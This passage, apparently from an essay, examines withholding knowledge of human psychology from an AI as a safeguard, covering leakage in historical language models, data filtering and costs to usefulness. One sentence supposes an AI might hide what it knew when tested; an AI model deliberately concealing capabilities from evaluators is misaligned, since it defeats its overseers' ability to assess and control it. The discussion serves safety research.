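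Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found the same problem with economic history. They gave language models a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Some of the models had trained only on earlier text, so they couldn't have known the answer. Those models still scored up to 0.64, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1, because they could make reasonable guesses based on the date and era. The researchers recommend comparing a model with one that can't know the answers, instead of with chance. To test for knowledge of human psychology this way, engineers would need a second AI that they were already sure knew nothing about people.

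A low score wouldn't prove that the AI was ignorant of people either. The questions might not cover what it had worked out, or it might have a reason to hide what it knew.

Developers of historical language models have trouble keeping out everything after a certain year, though their task is much easier, since a web address in a Victorian book is far easier to spot than a trace of human nature in a program. *A Language Model from 1913* lists library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses among the ways modern information gets into old books. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Another model, talkie, correctly named the American president in 1936, although its texts were supposed to stop at the end of 1930. The developers of the 1913 model filtered out many such traces, and when they taught it to follow instructions, they allowed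 only answers made from the words of an old document plus a few basic words such as "the". They still describe removing every leak as a challenge.

A safeguard can be worth having even if nobody can certify it. Each bit of relevant evidence that engineers remove roughly doubles the number of accounts of its makers that fit what the AI can see, and some bits are easy to remove. The engineers in the thought experiment could withhold the comments and change history and archive only a compiled file without names, or they could archive nothing. They can't count the bits that remain, so they have good reason to follow Bostrom's advice and not make ignorance the main safeguard.

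### The price in usefulness

The 1913 model has 7.24 billion weights and correctly answered 43 percent of a set of fairly easy school science questions. A modern model with only 4 billion weights got 77 percent. Part of the gap exists because the 1913 model had much less text to train on, which is also a result of leaving out nearly everything written since 1913.

Removing one subject does much less damage to a model. Rathi and Radford's filter slightly weakened their models in biology, which borders on medicine, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. Human psychology has no clear border with other subjects, because it appears in novels, court reports and cookery books, and a physics textbook may explain momentum with two impatient skaters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. The results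 of a particular psychology experiment fit that description, but most of what a reader learns about jealousy or embarrassment does not.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people is therefore most practical when its job is narrow. AlphaZero mastered chess without studying human games, and a system that searches for mathematical proofs could in principle start from axioms and send its results to a proof checker. Nobody knows how much ability such a system would lose by starting without human mathematics, since the systems that proved VP ≠ VNP had learned from it. An AI that treats patients or teaches children has to know about people.

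O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, as a compromise, a company could leave dangerous biology out of the model's weights and let trusted users supply it from a database when they need it. That seems sensible for a subject few users ask about. It would be much harder with human psychology, because people reveal some of it whenever they write in their own words. A mathematician who types "Sorry to bother you again, but is this lemma true?" shows the AI that people apologise for taking up one another's time.
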